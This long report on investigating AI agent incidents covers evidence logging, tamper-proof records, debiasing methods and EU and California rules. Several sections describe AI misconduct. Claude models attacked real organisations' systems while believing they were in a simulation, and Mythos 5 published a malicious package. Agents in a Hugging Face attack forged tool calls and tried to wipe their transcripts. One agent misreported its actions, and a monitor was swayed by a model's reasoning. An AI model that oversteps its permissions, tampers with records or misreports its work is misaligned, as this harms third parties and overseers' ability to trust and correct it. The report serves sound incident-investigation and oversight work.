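Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on a trustworthy answer isn't necessarily irrational, and they are right, because a solution that reaches the wrong answer must contain an error somewhere. But the correct answer doesn't show where the error is, and the monitors used it as if it did. With the answer, they named the exact first error in 37.9% of flawed solutions, up from 26.1%, but they also named a step after the true first error more often, in 34.7% of cases instead of 20.9%. Records that start late also shift blame toward later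 steps. False answers are a practical risk too, since 16 of the 99 official answers that the researchers examined closely turned out to be wrong or physically defective.

### A verdict that arrives before the evidence

Investigators often receive somebody else's conclusion along with the record. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects AI judges that can query databases, run code and inspect files for themselves. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict to the judge's.

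In the paper's opening example, an agent moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When given a note calling the run a failure, the same judge still confirmed all 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and failed it. This is only one example, but across four judges and five collections of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct.

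In two-thirds to three-quarters of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge looked at the evidence, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. Those models also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations, though harder cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five collections, judges were more easily led to condemn good work than to approve bad work.

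Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It differs from hindsight because the note was false, whereas the shop's investigator is right that the orders are gone. The investigator still risks mixing a fact with a verdict. "The live orders are gone" is an outcome, and "the agent ignored its instructions" is a conclusion drawn from it. An AI judge that receives both in its instructions may treat the conclusion as settled. Prior verdicts can also help, since the note sometimes prompted a judge to correct its own mistaken verdict. A simple warning not to defer removed many of those corrections as well.

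### Lessons from bad luck

An outcome can continue to affect decisions after the investigation ends. Many agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next one. Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck in one run leads agents to write lessons that change how they act in later runs.

In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could choose between two tools, and a log of hundreds of earlier runs showed that one was more reliable. A script described a previous run in which the agent had picked the more reliable tool and it had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. Then a fresh session of the same model, which had the full log and knew about the failure, read the lesson and picked a tool.

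On average across 11 models, sessions given the lesson picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Sessions given an irrelevant note instead picked it 0.4% of the time, although they knew about the same failure. The lesson contained no new observations, so it added no evidence against the better tool. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

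Most of the effect came from tasks whose logs didn't include a statement that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure might mean that the tool had developed a fault, so switching wasn't clearly irrational. Where information in the log ruled this out, the effect was about a quarter as large.

Good luck distorted later choices much less than bad luck did. Nakayashiki found that when the worse tool had happened to succeed, sessions with the lesson from that run picked it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for sessions with an irrelevant note. This asymmetry matters for incident reports because people write them after failures. If the shop's lesson from its accident is "never trust the configuration file", the next agent might ignore a file that is right 98% of the time and guess an address instead. The study used artificial choices and a single lesson, though, so it can't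 show how often this happens in practice.

### Models that believed they were in a simulation

The hardest question about hindsight is what an agent should have realized at the time. Anthropic has had to answer this about its own models, and it changed its answer within six weeks.

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden secret. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described three such incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had, "arguably reasonably",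 mistaken real systems for simulated ones. These exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism is not clear proof that it is real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) withdrew that reading and added a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Anthropic already knew how the three original incidents had ended when it wrote the first account, so it changed its reading because of closer study, not because it learned of a worse outcome.

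The models had evidence on both sides:

| Model | Signs that the systems were real | Reasons to think otherwise | What the model concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Protection against bots on a sign-up page, real web domains, outside computers installing its software | The instructions, unfamiliar certificate authorities, the date | It was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Genuine security certificates, later a real company's name | The instructions, a well-known public storage site that was missing, replies that seemed too fast | It was in a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognized the company |
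| Claude Opus 4.7 | A live website with 433 users | A name nearly identical to the fictional target's, and a connection from the exercise network | The company was real but part of the exercise |

The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public site where Python programmers get most of their shared code, and 15 outside systems ran it. Dekker's advice helps sort the signs by when they appeared. Mythos 5 chose its plan around action 67 of roughly 1,880 but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. The outside systems installed it after that, so the installs count against the model's decision to continue but not against its original choice of plan.

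Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 as a sign that someone had staged the clock. This was a poor argument but an understandable one, because a model whose training data end earlier can't be certain that it is 2026. Readers who know that it was 2026 can misjudge the argument as absurd.

Other signs came early enough. At action 81 the model wrote that the bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. It never systematically tested whether it was.

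Anthropic tested whether the model could have interpreted the evidence correctly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time, and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly recognized only three results, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

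This comparison is weaker than it looks because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't seen the instructions that denied any internet access. Even an unbiased reader with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence before abandoning that idea. A tool result that looks plainly real in an excerpt may also have been less telling in context. The gap is too large to confidently attribute to these differences alone, but the 79% doesn't measure how obvious the truth was during the run.

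Anthropic's replays are more convincing. The researchers returned to action 67, added signs that the environment was real and let the model continue. With these signs, the model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Its actions hardly changed, and it went beyond the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. Because everything else stayed the same, neither the missing instructions nor the investigators' knowledge of the ending can explain this result. The model's doubts seem to have had little effect on its actions.

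When researchers paused the run at action 81 and asked for the probability that the target was real, Mythos 5 gave 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. Across all cases where it acknowledged some chance of harm and was asked the same question, it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. A 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers is a good reason to abandon an exercise, so the criticism of its decision to proceed holds even if a simulation was the more likely explanation.

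Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so adding a domain registration record that showed an established business barely changed its behaviour. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it accessed the site from about 69% to 23%. An investigator who asked only whether the model should have recognised that the company was real would have missed the mistaken belief that mattered, which was about permission.

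An investigator can also go too far in taking the agent's point of view. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning hidden, it flagged about 50%. Dekker's method calls for investigators to recover what the actor could see, which here means the tool results, but doesn't require them to accept the actor's interpretation of it.

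Anthropic was judging its own models, although the September reading is less favorable to them than the first. The company has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

The internal research model's case shows that a good ending can also mislead. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack once it recognized a real company, though Anthropic warned against concluding much from three incidents. When researchers later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 49% chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹²). If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer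 to the truth, and no one could have determined this from the original transcript, which records a single run that ended well.

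## What should be recorded, kept and disclosed

Anthropic found out how rarely its research model backed off, but it could do so only because it still had the model and could restart the run partway through. Long before a failure, companies choose what to log and when to delete it, and those choices limit what an investigator can find out.

Ezell and colleagues give the most detailed advice on what to keep. They want developers to store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component by default. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026), who work at Oracle, propose a structured record for each run and illustrate it with an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud infrastructure. The record's header lists the versions in use, the event that started the run, and the chain of people and systems that delegated authority to the agent. Each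 step has fields for what the agent intended, observed and concluded.

### A minimum record

The minimum record proposed below builds on both. Suggestions marked "New" go beyond them and are based on failures such as the online shop's accident and the Hugging Face attack. No law requires this whole list for an agent like the shop's.

| Field | What to keep | Wrong conclusion it helps prevent | Who asks for it |
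|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exact text from the developer, the scaffold and the user | The agent broke a rule (which nobody had given it) | Ezell and colleagues |
| Full input at each step | What the model received after any shortening or compaction | The agent ignored a warning (which never reached it) | Ezell and colleagues; marking the cuts is new |
| Output | Messages, commands and raw reasoning | The agent never considered the risk | Ezell and colleagues |
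| Tool calls and raw results | Requests and replies, captured independently of the agent | A forged reply is genuine | Ezell and colleagues; independent capture from Vispute and Kadam |
| Times and step numbers | Clock times and an unbroken count | Events happened in a different order, or nothing is missing | Ezell and colleagues; the count is new |
| Versions | Model, scaffold, tools and standing instructions | One unchanged system produced all the results | Both |
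| Configuration | Model settings, permissions and limits | The agent took a power (which somebody had given it) | Both |
| Sources of decisions | The file, line or message that supplied each important value | The fault began where the damage appeared | Vispute and Kadam, in part |
| State before and after | The affected data, files and accounts | The job succeeded because the agent reported success | Ezell and colleagues |
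| Gaps and resets | When the record stopped, resumed or lost text, and why | The agent did nothing during the gap | New |
| Human intervention | Approvals, edits and interruptions, with the person's role | The agent did something that a person did | New, apart from delegated authority |
| Selection | How many runs exist, how many the file contains, and the rule for choosing them | A few excerpts show the usual behaviour | New |

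In the shop's case, the entry for step 3 would contain the time, the version of the tool that opened the configuration file, and the file's full text at that moment. The entry for step 4 would contain the address db-04 and a pointer to the line that supplied it. Investigators need the pointer because they can't distinguish an error in the file from a misreading by the agent using telemetry alone. If the pointer leads to the line marked "test", the file was wrong, and if it leads to the line marked "production", the agent misread the file.

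The scaffold can create such a pointer without the agent's input. It gives each piece of incoming text an identifier, and when a later command contains a distinctive string such as "db-04", it searches the earlier text for that string. If it finds several matches, it should record them all rather than pick one. The method fails for values that the agent calculates or rewords, and for actions the agent decides not to take.

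Vispute and Kadam also want the agent to state its reasons as it works because, they argue, two runs can make the same tool calls for different reasons. One agent checks a network component because it plans to go through every layer in order, another because of a code in an error message, and a later reader may be unable to tell which. Vispute and Kadam concede that an agent can make up a tidy reason after the fact, but point out that doctors' case notes are also self-reported and still useful. That defence is reasonable for comparing thousands of runs, but in a dispute about one failure, the agent's stated reason needs its own field, labelled as the agent's statement, so that nobody confuses it with a link that software generated.

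To find out why the shop's file was out of date, the investigator would also need the history of the file and of the servers. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for each new version of a model, covering training data, learning methods and scaffold code. The shop's equivalent would be a version history of its configuration files, showing who changed what and when.

The model should also be kept as evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter. The deletion looks the same either way, so the company has to investigate further, for example by rerunning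 the model under changed conditions. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators of severe incidents access to the same model version in the same runtime environment. A business that rents a model can't preserve it, and can only ask the developer to do so before retiring it.

### Protecting the original

On October 6, 2026, METR published a post on AI systems that cover up misbehaviour. According to the summary in its *Updates*, METR argues in the post that companies should treat the tools that log their systems' actions as security-critical infrastructure. An agent can interfere with a record by altering an entry after the logger has stored it or by getting a false entry into the log.

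To prevent the agent from altering the log, the logger should send each entry to a separate account that allows additions but not edits or deletions. No password or token that the agent holds or could find should work on that account. Ruling out credentials the agent could find is the difficult part, since PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

False entries need a different defence, because safe storage preserves them along with the true ones. A transcript that the agent can alter needs an independent record to compare it with. Wijk and colleagues found forgery in only a small share of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and they could still learn a great deal from the rest. noze's commentary on the forged tool calls, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, therefore goes too far in its heading "The transcript is not evidence".

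Vispute and Kadam propose three independent loggers. The first sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and reply. The second records commands the agent runs on the command line, and the third records when files are created, changed or deleted. The agent can read these logs but not write to them. After the run, a program compares the logs with the agent's account and produces a score from 0 to 1, which falls if the agent has hidden or invented calls. In their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn.

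Support for this design is preliminary, and Vispute and Kadam describe testing on varied workloads as work in progress. A determined agent could look for ways around the loggers. For instance, the second logger would miss programs that another program starts without using the command line. Other monitoring systems have had weaknesses too. METR's list of posts describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which testers found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

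A cryptographic hash makes later changes detectable. It is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, *hᵢ* is its code and *H* is the hash function. If somebody removed the warning from step 6 of the shop's log, the codes for steps 6, 7 and 8 would no longer match.

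Two kinds of tampering defeat a simple hash chain. Somebody who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, and somebody who deletes the last entries leaves a shorter chain that is still consistent. The company can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider, such as an auditor. If it does this every ten minutes, nobody can rewrite older entries undetected, but the newest entries, which a crash is also most likely to destroy, stay exposed until the next message. No hash can show that an entry was true when the logger stored it, or that the logger stored everything.

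People will still need shorter and redacted copies. Each copy should identify the original by its hash, name the person or program that made the copy, and list the changes. Under this rule, Cruise would have had to label the video it made for journalists as a slowed excerpt and specify where in the original it ended.

Hashes can also make redactions visible. The company hashes each entry separately and publishes the complete list of hashes. A reader of the redacted copy can then check the visible entries and see how many were removed and from where. Short entries need a random secret value added before hashing, because otherwise a reader could uncover a redacted phone number, for example, by hashing every possible number until one matched.

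A chain of custody lists everyone who has held a piece of evidence, when they held it and what they did with it. In the shop's case, it would include the engineer's later correction of the configuration file. Custody was a weak point of the Hugging Face investigation. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. The investigators could check how much of the message board's activity their transcripts covered, but their task did not include reviewing how OpenAI had collected and preserved the evidence.

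### What existing rules secure

The European Union's AI Act sets specific logging duties for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. These systems include AI used in hiring or policing, or as a safety component in certain products. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they must be able to automatically record "events" relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, throughout their lifetime. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider could argue that a list of tool names, times and statuses is enough, although such a list rarely shows where a failure began.

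Article 12 lists minimum log contents for only one category of system, remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match and who verified the result. It need not include input that led to no match. An investigator can therefore examine the image if the system wrongly identifies a passer-by, but if it fails to recognize a wanted person, the log may show only that the system was running.

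According to the original text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), written by a vendor, interprets the rules strictly and argues that neither manual exports nor a person's notes would satisfy them.

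An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It took effect on July 27, 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

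Technical standards could eventually make "events" more precise. ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging in AI systems, deals with the logging of events, like the Act. But a company is legally presumed to comply with the Act only if it follows a harmonised European standard. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, one such standard has been published so far, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

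As adopted in 2024, Article 73 of the Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. Before informing the authorities, providers may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is close to a duty to preserve evidence, but it applies to the system and does not specify which logs to save.

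The revised timetable in *Article 113* postpones the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter and has applied since August 2, 2026. Until the classification rules take effect, Article 73's duty to report probably has little practical reach.

Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues cite a draft code of practice that asked developers to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that keeps few logs could meet that standard with a thin report. According to the amendment's preamble, the amended Act also provides for the EU's AI Office to request information and inspect companies on site when it supervises systems built on their own general-purpose models, but inspectors can examine only what a company still has.

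California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. As enacted, the law requires each report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not transcripts. The law's redaction rule is a more useful template for incident records. A developer that redacts a safety document it must publish has to describe the redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

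METR asked for much more in its proposal of July 28, 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, interview staff, and search the training data with AI classifiers. Such searches could show how often similar behaviour occurred in training. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner.

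| Rule or proposal | Full content or events | How long | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | Full content | A default period of unspecified length, longer after an incident | Investigators, on request |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events | At least six months, once the duties apply | Providers and deployers, with access for authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A report on the incident | Sets no period for logs | National authorities |
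| SB 53 | A short report on the incident | Sets no period for logs | California's emergency office |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Events | Creates no legal duty by itself | Companies that adopt it |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Events by default, content if the operator chooses | Set no period | Whoever operates the software |
| METR's July 2026 proposal | Full transcripts, with models and training data | No period reported | Independent researchers |

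The two laws require only records of events or short reports, and the two proposals that would preserve full content are voluntary. The shop's accident would probably fall outside both laws, because clearing a database is not a high-risk use under the EU's definition and the accident neither killed anyone nor came close to causing a catastrophe. The record of the accident would depend on the shop's own settings and its contract with the agent's vendor.

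### Cost and volume

Storing text is cheap. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation averaged three million tokens each, they would fill about 16 gigabytes, assuming about four characters per token. Storing that much in an ordinary cloud service costs less than a dollar a month.

Poorly designed logging can greatly increase the volume of saved records. At each step, a model typically receives the earlier conversation and the new text. If a run has *n* steps and each adds *s* tokens, saving the full input every time takes *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. A run of 1,000 steps that each add 2,000 tokens would take about a billion tokens to save this way, although it contains only two million tokens of distinct text.

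A better logger stores each piece of text once and, for each step, keeps an ordered list of the pieces the model received. Investigators can then rebuild the exact input at any step, including after compaction. Screenshots and video take up far more space, so a company may have to keep them for a shorter time.

Reading records costs more than storing them. The model access that OpenAI gave the investigators came to roughly $300 per transcript. But a company pays such costs only when it investigates, so they are a better reason to index records well than to record less.

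Keeping every full record indefinitely would still be excessive, mainly because of the private information inside. Tiered retention is a compromise. The periods here are illustrative, though the six months match the AI Act's minimum:

| Runs | What the company keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| All | Full record | 30 days |
| Higher-risk runs, plus a random 1% of the others | Full record | Six months |
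| All | Step list, versions, hashes and marked gaps | Two years |
| Any run connected to an incident | Full record, the model if available, and a copy of the environment | Until the investigation and any legal case end |

Ezell and colleagues likewise suggest keeping logs for longer when incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases through a user's account. The rule for choosing which runs' logs to keep longer should depend on what the tools can do. Selecting any run with a bulk deletion would have included the shop's deletion, while selecting only runs on "production" servers would have excluded it, because db-04 was described as a test server in the file and by the agent.

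The random sample shows what ordinary runs look like, but it will miss most rare behaviour.

A company can set retention periods by measuring how long its past failures took to come to light. The gap in OpenAI's audit logs, for example, came to light after about three months. Researchers used a similar method for crash recorders, timing drivers' actions to set the recording window.

An incident hold suspends automatic deletion as soon as somebody suspects a failure. A complaint, a security alert or a mismatch between the agent's closing message and the state of the data could trigger one. The hold should also cover records of other runs that used the same credentials and of earlier changes to the systems involved, which at the shop would include the server move. A hold can't restore anything that has already been deleted, and it never starts if nobody notices the failure.

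### Privacy, secrets and security

Agents' logs can contain customers' messages, health details and passwords. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs in incident reports and complete ones for investigators, with anonymized identifiers for users. A company can also encrypt the sensitive fields separately, so that staff who maintain the system see only the structure of a run. It can then record every decryption in an access log.

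When the law requires a company to delete a person's data, the company can leave a marker with the date and reason, so that later readers know something is missing. Deletion protects the person's privacy, but if the deleted text contained the instruction that caused the failure, investigators may no longer be able to identify the cause.

Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that agreements to store nothing can rule out a fuller investigation, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. But these rules do little for a trustworthy customer who has an accident. Such a customer could keep the full record on its own systems while the developer keeps only hashes, which investigators could use to confirm that the customer's copy is unchanged. The developer still couldn't search for the same fault across all its customers.

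Passwords and access tokens should never appear in a log in readable form. The logger can replace each one with a code calculated from it and a secret key, so that the same token always gets the same code. In the PocketOS case, investigators could then trace the token from the file where the agent found it to the deletion, without being able to use the token themselves. They would also need a list of the token's permissions, because they couldn't work these out from the code.

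Trade secrets are harder to handle, because investigators may need the scaffold's code or the model itself. Ezell and colleagues propose on-site access or special interfaces with technical support. They cite the testing of OpenAI's o1 model by UK and US government institutes before its release as an example of cooperation. New questions can come up after an on-site visit ends, as the Hugging Face investigators found. An agreement could give investigators the right to return or send further questions while they write.

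On-site access also leaves the public dependent on people the company let in. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argued that the report could not count as independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the investigators again. The commenter wanted investigators to have the sort of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has when it investigates transport accidents, by law if necessary. OpenAI did let the investigators return twice, but a company that can refuse future access has influence over them even if it redacts nothing.

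Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for breaking into a system. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests dividing information by its purpose. The public would learn whether access has been paused, why there is an investigation, who is conducting it and when to expect an update, while officials and independent evaluators would see much more. This is sensible in the first days, when facts are uncertain and attackers may still be active. But outsiders could not check the conclusions if the arrangement became permanent, so the company should set a date for reviewing what it has withheld.

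Investigators can also state whether the withheld material is important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, begins with a redaction statement like the one in the Hugging Face report. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what is important. The statement also covers only information that METR received and then withheld, not information that a company never supplied.

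Legal risk gives companies a reason to record less, because a detailed log can become evidence against the company that kept it. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage thorough documentation. Turri suggests a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials can investigate, and a channel for engineers to report failures anonymously. A mandatory system would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet, provided it also set minimum requirements for logs. An anonymous engineer could alert officials to a failure the company had hidden, but might be unable to supply the transcript without revealing who they were.

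## How to read and report an incomplete record

Few companies keep everything in the minimum record, so investigators will go on drawing conclusions from records with holes in them. Seven steps can make those conclusions more reliable:

1. List the gaps before looking for a cause. For each one, note what is missing, who or what removed it, and whether the failure itself could have done so.
2. Estimate coverage, for instance by tracing a random sample from a second source, as the Hugging Face investigators did with messages.
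3. Write down two or three rival explanations and the traces that each would have left.
4. Read original material before summaries, labels and ratings.
5. Learn the outcome as late as possible, and write down a judgment first.
6. Look for a record that another party made.
7. Grade each conclusion and name the finding that would change it.

Most of these steps come from forensic science, psychology and accident investigation. Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on AI failures, and parts of it have done badly in tests on people.

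### Gaps that the failure may have caused

A gap in a record is most dangerous when the behaviour under investigation could have caused it. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to force a reset of the container they ran in, which would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts, including evidence of the attempt. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded by July 13, but they note that they might not have seen one. They are still fairly confident that none had succeeded, because agents on the message board, which kept its messages through resets, had a long history of failing at this.

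The investigators make a similar argument about forged tool calls. Ambitious forgery might leave no trace, but agents would probably have made some half-successful attempts along the way, and the investigators found only small, obvious tests. They also noticed no messages announcing a bigger success, though they did not search the board thoroughly for them.

Both arguments depend on what else the record would contain if the suspicion were true. Such reasoning can show that the suspicion is unlikely, but it can't rule it out. A thorough search of the board would be a good test of the second argument.

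### Evidence before suspects

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but they were wrong. In *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) identify several sources of the error. A computer search had suggested Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners then compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each separately, and the colleagues who checked their work already knew their conclusion.

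To avoid this, sequential unmasking requires the examiner to analyse and document the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) added limits on later changes to the analysis and called the result linear sequential unmasking. Examiners first state how confident they are in their analysis. A laboratory can then cap the number of changes, allow additions but no deletions, or have a second examiner, who doesn't know the first one's view, review any change to a confident judgment. Some changes will be harmless noise, since fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice in one study judged them differently 10% of the time.

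In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to any kind of forensic evidence. Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a detective who should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. For an AI agent's run, these criteria suggest the following order:

1. Instructions, tool results and the files the agent read
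2. The agent's commands
3. Its reasoning
4. Its closing message
5. Other people's summaries and labels
6. The outcome

The reasoning comes after the commands because it can persuade the reader, as it persuaded the Anthropic monitor to accept Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation.

Experts don't always agree on the order in which to review evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would work through a child's police interview and a suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, then watch the recording, then turn to the suspect's statement. Sixteen would swap the first two steps. Those who put the recording first called it the original and most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. An original record can therefore be more accurate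 than a transcript but also more likely to bias the reviewer.

### What happened when researchers tested the order

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, gave 308 people the case of a fictitious man convicted of rape. Most had no experience working on such cases. A standard risk scale put the man's chance of reoffending below average. Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

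| When participants read the irrelevant details | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After applying the scale | 72% |
| Before applying the scale | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the details helped, but delaying them made little difference. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it reduced bias. When the researchers excluded the quarter of participants who had misapplied the scale, the ratio fell to 2.75, so the result is not strong evidence that a delay is useless. But *Blind to the Truth?*, a second experiment with 467 people, also found that a delay gave no protection when participants judged a victim's statement.

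Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected to the first experiment, arguing that examiners should never see irrelevant details and that telling participants the scale's correct result was unrealistic. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere accept that the feedback was unrealistic but argue that forensic psychologists usually can't avoid irrelevant information. Similarly, AI investigators eventually need to know the outcome. The experiment also tested only the order of information, not the rules on stating confidence and limiting changes.

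Bias seems to affect answers to narrow questions less than overall verdicts. In *Blind to the Truth?*, background information did not affect participants' scores on four specific criteria, but it strongly affected their final judgment of credibility. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael had professional investigators and students separate the opinions in a witness statement from the potential facts. Those who did this before judging the case mistook fewer opinions for facts, but their views on what had caused the event were no different.

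An AI incident report should answer narrow questions separately, such as whether the warning reached the agent and what the file contained. Readers can then check whether the conclusion about the cause follows from those answers. Investigators should also keep their first written interpretation of the record, even if doing so doesn't make them less biased, because it lets others see how that interpretation changed after they learned more.

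Ratings from software deserve the same caution as verdicts from people. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that people thought a face looked more like a suspect's when they believed the technology had given it a higher match score, although the scores were random. An investigator with a thousand transcripts needs an analysis agent's ratings, but a colleague could hide the ratings and mix the flagged passages with some random ones before a person reads the passages.

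### Withholding the outcome and considering the opposite

Investigators can't forget how a run ended, but they can have someone who doesn't know the ending judge the agents' decisions. For example, a colleague could cut the online shop's transcript after step 6, mix it with similar runs that ended well, and ask a reader which agents should have stopped.

Fingerprint researchers have tried a similar line-up, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene print with several prints instead of only the suspect's. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the usual comparison 4 out of 5 for biasing power and a line-up 2, because a line-up makes examiners more conservative. These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based on earlier experiments. Withholding the outcome is easier when the reader is an AI model, because a new session starts with no information about how the run ended.

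People who already know the outcome can try considering the opposite, which means giving reasons events could have turned out differently. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists read a case history and learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct. Those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias.

Considering alternatives can also backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking people for ten thoughts about alternative outcomes increased hindsight bias, apparently because people took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. Two or three good alternatives are therefore better than a long list. Neither experiment involved long technical records. An instruction to eliminate rival causes helped some of the AI models that Zhu and Pu tested as diagnosticians, but not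 others.

### Records and readings from other people

Another party's record is useful because it may have different gaps. After the PocketOS deletion, for instance, the hosting company recovered data that its customer had thought lost. The online shop could ask its hosting company for connection logs, which the agent could not have altered. Two reports that rely on the same transcript are not independent, even if different people wrote them.

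When a record is hard to interpret, investigators can seek independent readings of it. The NTSB, for example, has a group transcribe cockpit recordings. Even so, *Group Chairman's Factual Report* (Cushman, 2005) includes a warning that parts of its transcript could mislead out of context and that nobody should draw conclusions from the transcript alone.

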